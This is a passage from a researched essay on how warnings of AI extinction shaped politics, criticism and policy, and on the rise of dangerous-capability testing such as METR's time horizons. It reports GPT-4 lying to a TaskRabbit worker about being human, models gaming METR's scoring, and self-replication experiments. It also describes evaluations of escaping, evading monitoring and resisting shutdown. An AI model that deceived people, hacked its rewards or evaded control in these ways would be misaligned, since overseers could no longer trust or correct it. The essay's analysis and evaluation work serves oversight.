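| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks would have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change in perceived impact, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as the earlier drop looks unlikely.

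Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes, who was not initially an ally of the people giving the warnings, summarised the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on Less Wrong, objected to the phrase but welcomed the finding, on the grounds that any bias in the researchers would have favoured the opposite result.

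We can't learn much about legislatures from these experiments. Participants could rate every risk nine out of ten, but a committee has limited time, and if it discusses extinction all morning, it can't discuss facial recognition in that time. Participants also read five headlines once, while a minister may hear the same message from advisers for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether the warnings changed funding, the choice of experts or what regulators worked on. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

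Swoboda and colleagues point to politicians' action on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite Grunewald (2023), which found that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that funders were still supporting organisations in the field. At the Senate hearing where Sam Altman testified, most of the senators also asked about present concerns such as elections, copyright and jobs.

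These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not that they got as much time as they would have without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on the Bletchley summit. They accept that Britain emphasised existential risk there, and compare this to climate summits putting global warming ahead of habitat loss. But a climate summit is about the climate by definition, whereas Britain chose which of AI's problems its summit would cover, and the critics objected to that choice.

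The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, answered the critics differently in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said people used the word "existential" for threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. She described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, the family of a young father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

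The White House planned this redefinition. A background note for reporters lists defining AI safety this way as one of the speech's three key goals (reproduced in American Presidency Project, 2023). Harris was framing the issue in Robert Entman's sense, by changing which problems "AI safety" brought to mind. Her examples of threats to humanity's existence all involved people misusing AI. She did not mention a machine escaping control, which many signatories of the extinction statement feared most.

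The speech suggests that the summit gave advocates for present harms an audience they might not otherwise have had. Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute and an initial commitment of $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes including workers' rights, transparency and preventing discrimination. But she evidently thought the wider agenda needed defending. Her definition also let an official claim to be working on existential threats without doing anything about loss of control.

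There is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms, but it is unproven whether they displaced other work in government. Testing this would require counting hearings, staff and grants before and after 2023, and comparing governments that heard a lot about extinction with those that did not.

### Did it serve the industry?

Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction can benefit AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and fundraising. It also makes the companies' experts seem indispensable to governments that want to regulate AI. Media companies benefit too, because stories about doom attract readers.

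The charge that talk of extinction served the industry requires evidence that companies promoted the warnings, that officials changed policy in response, and that the change favoured the companies at the public's expense. Some critics also claim that the companies intended this outcome from the start. Evidence that a company benefited is not enough, because a warning can benefit a company by accident.

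Critics also disagree about what the companies wanted. Some think executives talked about future machines to avoid rules on the products they were already selling. Others think the companies wanted rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. A company might want both light rules on its present products and licences for future ones, but the same law can't count as proof of both theories. If critics take a strict law as proof that companies wanted to shut out competitors, and a weak law as proof that they wanted to escape regulation, no outcome could count against the charge of self-interest.

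Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, sets out the first theory in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He starts with the tobacco executives who met in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, do something new by exaggerating a future danger so that present ones look small and claiming that only they can control it. He points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a pause in March 2023 and that none of them paused. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen praised voluntary rules designed by American companies seconds after quoting the extinction statement, and says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

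Swoboda and colleagues also compare AI companies to the tobacco industry, but they conclude that AI executives probably owe their influence to money and power and did not need to talk about extinction to get it. Tobacco and energy companies had great influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear. They add that frightening officials would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened officials tend to regulate more. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company trying to spread alarm would have little reason to do.

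Both sides have a stake in this debate. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, and Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Kayser-Bril's evidence consists mostly of timing. Musk's conduct looks bad, since he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter. But the institute that wrote the letter sells no AI, and the signatories wanted everyone to stop together, which did not commit any of them to stop alone. Kayser-Bril also says American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. That year's White House report did discuss superintelligent machines escaping control, but gave the prospect little weight. The final AI Act also gave the Commission powers that could restrict the release of general-purpose models, which fits poorly with the idea of a strategy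 to prevent regulation. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on a plan in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Swoboda and colleagues sometimes accept weak evidence. They cite the fact that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator unacceptable and took it offline as evidence that companies worry about immediate harms. But a company can fix an embarrassing product and still steer legislators' attention towards distant dangers.

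Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Evidence would start with access, such as meetings, trips and company-funded staff. An investigator would then need to trace a change in a law to a company's request, and show that the change helped the company and hurt the public. To blame talk of extinction, the investigator would also need to show that ordinary lobbying would not have produced the same change. The most revealing documents would be internal emails, or records of what companies' lobbyists requested in private while their executives gave warnings in public.

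There is plenty of evidence that the AI industry had access to policymakers. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, as Congress prepared to consider AI legislation. The aides met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which wanted Congress to override state rules on AI. *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* (The Asia Business Daily, 2023) described how AI companies supported an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme that had placed six researchers in Senate offices. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying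 in 2022, though most of that year had passed before ChatGPT came out.

None of this influence depended on talk of extinction. Newsom's veto is also hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings gave companies the laws they wanted, because he rejected the catastrophic-risk bill partly because of the burden it could place on California's AI companies. The record supports the claims that companies have great influence and that warnings of extinction can be useful to them, but it is still an inference about motive to say that executives used the warnings to capture regulators.

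### A narrow ideology?

The third charge concerns the people who made extinction a public issue. Critics say these people share unusual beliefs about transforming humanity, and that these beliefs explain their fear of AI more than evidence does. Critics also say that rich donors have given the group more influence over policy than its numbers justify. They conclude that governments should discount the warnings.

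Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, named the beliefs TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology, and extropians and cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning.

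*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru and Torres at Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the *First Monday* paper in which they set out the thesis. They ask why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal, and trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that this history still shapes the field's attitudes, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system as loosely defined as AGI for safety, so engineers should build systems for specific tasks. That last argument doesn't depend on the history, and someone who fears extinction could accept it.

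The social links are real, since Bostrom and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, all spoke at the Singularity Summit. But Turing, Wiener and Good gave the warning long before effective altruism existed, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to it from mainstream AI research.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the label describes some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider who doesn't know these assumptions will struggle to follow their argument. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI and have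 no interest in settling space. Brennan's example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen also weakens the label as a guide to policy, because it covers people who want opposite policies on AI.

Brennan also answers the claim that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions of future ones. People who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years can be afraid without caring about the far future, so the main disagreement is about facts. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so someone can reject the whole bundle and still want AI development to stop.

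Even so, knowing where an idea came from can give a listener reason to check who chose the experts and whose interests they left out. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general aim of making AI safe from the particular version that gives AGI a grand role in human history. They add that the critics of TESCREAL acknowledge that they are unsure how many AI developers hold these views.

The evidence about influence is more concrete. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on 13 October 2023 (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds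 and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such placements. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowships to influence particular policies. Fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. One fellow had helped run the government's free home COVID test programme. Zwetsloot had worked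 briefly as a contractor for OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy committed $30 million in 2017. Critics therefore had some reason to treat the donor network and the industry as connected.

A later report, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures, another foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The report's clearest examples of policy work concern limits on selling advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these limits, but so do national security hawks who have no interest in extinction risk. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on chip exports, and his office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow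 had helped shape it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. A source close to Horizon replied that the fellows disagreed about effective altruism and that some had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

Stretton's objection doesn't depend on proof that a fellow changed a law, because a conflict of interest exists even if nobody acts on it. The bigger claim, that the fellows turned Congress away from present harms, requires evidence of their influence that the reporting does not provide. Donors bought access, much as companies did through the science association's programme and the trip to Austin.

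The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 hurt effective altruism more directly. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. The staff of his philanthropic fund, which had supported work on AI risk, resigned that month and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of its promised grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit.

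The FTX case gave critics a real example of what they feared, that people who think they are saving the world will excuse almost anything. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes people who do terrible things. That is a fair defence of the members but a weaker one of the movement, whose leading donor had for years been an advertisement for its ideas. The scandal seems to have done limited damage to the warnings about AI. In the year after FTX failed, Rishi Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the extinction statement, and they could point to Hinton and Bengio instead of the movement's donors. The scandal may have made effective altruism a worse way for officials to learn about the subject, but they were finding other ways at the time.

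### The free-market complaint

Free-market critics share the suspicion of companies and ideologues but want the opposite remedy. They call the warnings a "technopanic", a word the American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in the early 2010s for public scares about technology that go beyond the evidence. They argue that people have repeatedly feared new technologies and usually been wrong, that fear of AI follows the same pattern, and that rules made in a panic will do more harm than they prevent. The think tank that gave Musk and Hawking its "Luddite Award" in 2016 had made much the same case.

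Andreessen's June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, made a version of the regulatory capture charge by comparing campaigners for AI rules to the Baptists and bootleggers of American Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the bootleggers made money from the ban. In his account, the modern bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups. Andreessen has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, later made a similar accusation, alleging an organised campaign.

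Past false alarms are a reason to be sceptical of new warnings, but the record looks more reassuring than it should if people remember the panics that came to nothing and think of the accurate warnings as "regulation" or "public health". Calling the warning about AI a panic remains an assertion until someone compares it with a fair sample of past warnings, including those that proved right, and shows that it resembles the false alarms.

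Oldenburg and Papyshev found that Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 often dismissed critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and associated their worries with Frankenstein and the Terminator. It made little distinction between opponents who fear extinction and those who fight discrimination. Although these two groups quarrel with each other, Bristow and colleagues find that both distrust technology companies to police themselves and that they support many of the same regulations. A government that accepted Nature's complaint would regulate present products more strictly, while one that accepted Andreessen's would leave both present and future systems largely alone.

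## How did the case move from thought experiments to tests of AI systems?

While campaigners and their critics argued about the word "extinction", researchers were turning parts of the warning into problems they could test in a laboratory. They had started in June 2016, seven years before the extinction statement, with the paper on cleaning robots that the Obama administration quoted that autumn.

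### Accidents instead of superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that researchers would get further by studying accidents. It cited Bostrom's book and did not claim that he was wrong, but it warned that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended, which happens because the designers gave a system the wrong objective, could not check its work often enough, or trained it badly for the conditions it met.

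"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents into five problems and illustrated each with a cleaning robot. The robot may break a vase while it works (side effects) or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It may throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every item it discards (scalable oversight). While learning, it may try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits that work in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

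Theorists had long worried about "wireheading", in which a machine seizes the source of its own reward. Amodei and colleagues kept this alarming version of the argument but treated it as one kind of reward hacking. They noted that if a person supplies the reward, the machine has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Two items earlier in the same list, they described a robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward depends on how much bleach it uses.

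The engineering vocabulary suited people who wanted something from government. In 2016 comments to the White House that MIRI reproduced, Google's research laboratory X called the five problems "the right technical challenges". Bostrom's institute offered officials four "shovel ready" research topics, including reward hacking and how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption. But Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center wrote that, without "any quantifiable risk", officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms. The 2016 paper could not meet that standard because it proposed experiments and had no measurements of danger.

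### From the solar system to a vase

In 2002, Bostrom imagined a machine that turned the solar system into a calculating device because its only goal was to solve a mathematical problem. Amodei and colleagues described the same fault in general terms, saying that an objective that mentions one part of the world is implicitly indifferent to the rest. They illustrated it on a much smaller scale, with a robot that has to move a box across a room when a vase is in the way.

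To illustrate the failure with invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one for every step. The direct route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 90. The detour takes 14 steps and scores 86, so the robot takes the direct route. If the designer takes off 10 points for a broken vase, the direct route scores only 80 and the robot takes the detour.

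That works for one vase, but an office contains more things a robot could ruin than anyone could list. The designer could instead penalize the robot for any change to the room. But if the penalty depends on how the room looked at the start, the robot has a reason to stop a person from moving a chair. This is a smaller version of the problem of the robot that guards its off switch, and it comes from an attempt to make the robot safer. The designer can remove that incentive by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, although doing nothing can be harmful when the robot is holding something heavy.

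Amodei and colleagues then described an experiment in which a researcher builds a toy room, scatters vases differently in each round, and checks whether the robot learns to avoid them without being told to. Other researchers soon built a similar test as part of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple simulated environments. The agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings (*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021).

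Anyone can rerun such a test and get an answer, which was impossible with the thought experiment about the solar system. But the test examines only one premise of the philosophical case, the one about goals, and only in a weak machine. It provides no evidence about whether a stronger machine could overcome people trying to stop it. Officials who liked the vase examples in 2016 had therefore accepted less of Bostrom's argument than the shared logic might suggest.

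### What a model could do, and what it would do

By 2023 there were AI systems worth testing for the missing premise. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it gave access to early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper. The center tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire money and computing power, and avoid a shutdown. OpenAI reported that the model could not do these things effectively. In one exercise the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. The lie made headlines, although the overall result was reassuring. The testers could not vouch for the model OpenAI released, because they had not seen the final version and could not retrain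 the model to bring out hidden abilities. Their team later became METR.

Two months after the release, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a general scheme in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, combining capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test what a model is inclined to do. The group came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, and included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", which covers escaping and spreading to other machines. Their list of behaviours for alignment evaluations includes resisting shutdown, with a citation to *The Off-Switch Game*.

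They also proposed that developers should, as a rule of thumb, treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it has bad goals. This let officials avoid the hardest part of the philosophical case, which is what a machine would want. Someone who thinks machines will never have goals of their own can still support testing whether a model can help make bioweapons, because a terrorist could use that help. The rule probably won AI risk more allies than any change of vocabulary did. Under this rule, a model can fail the test even if nobody has shown that it would misbehave.

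More tests followed. *ANCHOR* (2026) lists a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini models in five areas of risk, and later experiments in which 11 of 32 AI systems replicated themselves. It is easier for a model to copy itself in a laboratory than to earn money and evade capture outside one. Even so, a minister who had read in 2023 that GPT-4 could not replicate would have had good reason to ask whether AI systems now could.

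### How to build a dangerous-capability evaluation

Testers follow roughly the same steps for any danger. The steps below are for self-proliferation, with details from METR's methods where they apply.

1. Describe the threat and the abilities it requires. Shevlane and colleagues mention breaking out of the local environment, exploiting gaps in monitoring, earning money, and using the money to rent computers that run more copies.

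2. Turn each ability into tasks with a clear end, such as renting a server and getting a program to run on it. Each task needs written instructions and a way to check the result, preferably automatic.

3. Find out how hard the tasks are for people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR times them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not distort the result. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average 70.

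4. Try hard to bring out the ability, a step that testers call elicitation. A model may fail because it lacks the skill or because its tools were badly set up. METR connects the model to software that lets it act, adjusts this on a small set of practice tasks, and only then moves on to the larger set that counts. Adjusting the software on the real tasks would inflate the score.

5. Run the tasks and score them. METR runs each one six times. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the mark. Reward hacking, a hypothetical fault of a cleaning robot in 2016, is now a practical nuisance for the people doing the measuring.

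6. Decide which score leads to which action, such as tighter security or a delayed release. This threshold depends on how much risk people will accept, and no measurement can settle that for them.

A success in step 5 shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because a more patient tester might have got a different result.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure does not concern any particular danger. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a scale that would work for both weak and strong models, and chose the time that a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The formula is:

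p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's time horizon, in the same units as t.
- b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR knows t and the results of the runs, and finds the h and b that best fit those results. Suppose a model has a horizon h of 60 minutes and b = 0.6, and a task takes a person t = 240 minutes. Because 240 is 60 doubled twice, log2 h − log2 t is −2. Multiplying by b gives −1.2, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) = 1 / 4.32, or about 0.23. On a 60-minute task, the logarithms cancel and p is exactly 0.5.

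A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. The same model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The study used 170 tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files was a shell script. One of the long ones, speeding up software for testing stock trades, took eight hours. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, or grew a little more than threefold each year.

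The length of tasks that AI models can complete is now growing faster. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR needed the new tasks because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, as it had warned since May.

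The 27-hour figure is how long the task would take a person, though people often take it to mean how long a model works unattended. The model usually finishes several times faster. It also doesn't complete every shorter task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

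The person in the comparison is also new to the code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on some of METR's own programming jobs than staff who knew the code. If that ratio held for the longest tasks, an insider could do 27 hours of a contractor's work in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

Statisticians have found other weak points in METR's time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that for 29% of the tasks in its previous set, METR used an expert's estimate of how long a human would take instead of timed attempts. They also found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check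 of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore well supported, but the horizon reported for any one model is much less certain.

The kind of task matters even more. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually check the answer. The November update also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI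 are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the ones the companies reported.

The chart has become famous anyway. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that a Google DeepMind engineer described it as "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* remarked that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting eagerly for its next update. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with encouraging calls for a slowdown from Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Bengio had signed the pause letter two years before the chart existed, so it can't have been what changed his mind, though it gave him something better to show an audience.

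### From tests to rules

Governments and companies began writing tests into their rules in the autumn of 2023.

| Rule | Words for the risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | weapons, cyberattacks, "evasion of human control or oversight" | companies report large training runs and safety test results to the government |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | "catastrophic risk" | the company tests its models and adds safeguards as their abilities grow |
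| EU AI Act, 2024, and its Code of Practice, 2025 | "systemic risk", including loss of control | evaluations, outside evaluators, incident reports |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "catastrophic risk", including AI that evades control | a published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | "critical harm", in the text that legislators passed in 2025 | much the same, with faster reports |
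| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | the risks in a company's own framework | a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | "advanced cyber capabilities" | voluntary testing before release |

Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It listed the evasion of human control as the third danger, after weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Within five months of the extinction statement, loss of control had reached the fourth level of official credibility in the United States, a binding duty, though only a duty to report. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

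Company frameworks lasted longer. Anthropic's scaling policy, as *ANCHOR* summarises it, defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. At first nobody could make a company follow its own framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR publishes for laboratory staff, explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

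The European rules apply from a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They should bring in outside evaluators for most new frontier models, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before its release. These standards became enforceable in August 2026. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, have to show that they comply in some other way. The code's security section tells companies to protect their models from insider threats, including dishonest employees and models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. Vinge had described this kind of escape in a thought experiment about a prisoner and his slow-witted jailers.

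Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Inside Global Tech (2025) called it the first law of its kind in the country. It covers AI that evades the control of its developers or users, and AI that commits murder, assault, extortion or theft on its own. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke deception, an exception that covers most of the laboratory results that have alarmed newspaper readers.

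The threshold for a disaster fell as the idea moved from papers into law. The 2023 statement concerned extinction. Shevlane and colleagues gave tens of thousands of deaths as an example of extreme harm, and Anthropic's policy refers to thousands. California's law sets the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025). Legislators could vote for that law without believing anything about superintelligence, which surely helped it pass but also makes the vote weak evidence that they had come to believe in the risk of extinction.

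New York's law follows California's closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. ZwillGen describes the 2025 text as requiring protocols to evaluate and mitigate "critical harm". Illinois went further by adding an auditor, but the auditor only checks whether a company is following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures are adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (June 2026). In exchange, the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and several safety groups opposed it.

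### Why the Trump administration came round

The federal government had never quite stopped testing AI systems. Its AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models before release for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, a list that does not include loss of control.

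In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. That frightened some federal officials, and the White House reversed course, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In early June Trump signed an order telling agencies to set up a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues,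 2026). In a post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that this was oversight and said oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

The argument inside the administration was about more than evidence. Transformer describes the signing of the order as a victory for the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director over David Sacks, who had tried to stop it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the order a mistake and a step toward licensing. Dave Kasten, another commentator, thought the 30-day review before release was a reasonable compromise but pointed out that it does not cover internal use. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI asked for more than Trump had ordered. It wanted a legal requirement that CAISI test the most powerful models, but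 without the authority to block them.

This episode is some of the best evidence on how much framing mattered. The test-based case was at least three years old by then, and Trump had revoked the earlier order that embodied it. He signed his own order after a particular model was found to have a specific ability, which suggests that advances in AI mattered more here than improved framing. Framing may still explain why officials considered testing at all, and why they considered it for hacking but not for loss of control.

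### A number, a threshold and someone to ask

In 2016, an official who took the warnings seriously could fund research and watch for milestones. Ten years later, officials can cite measurements in a briefing. These partly meet Hagemann's demand for a quantifiable risk, but METR's chart measures what models can do, and a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster.

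The official also has thresholds, which replace a debate about how worried to be with a yes-or-no question. Most are based on size. The European and Californian laws use the amount of computation in training, and California also uses revenue, with stricter duties starting at $500 million a year. Companies know both figures well before anything goes wrong, and a court can check them. But they are crude proxies for danger, since a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. Of these laws and orders, only Trump's order ties its threshold to a measured ability, and the measuring process is classified.

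An official who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon can now ask CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, without having to decide whether Bostrom was right. METR works with the British institute, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But it depends on AI companies for access to their models and for the computing credits it uses in its tests, so a company that disliked its findings could make its work much harder.

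### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence at both companies, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or set the terms.

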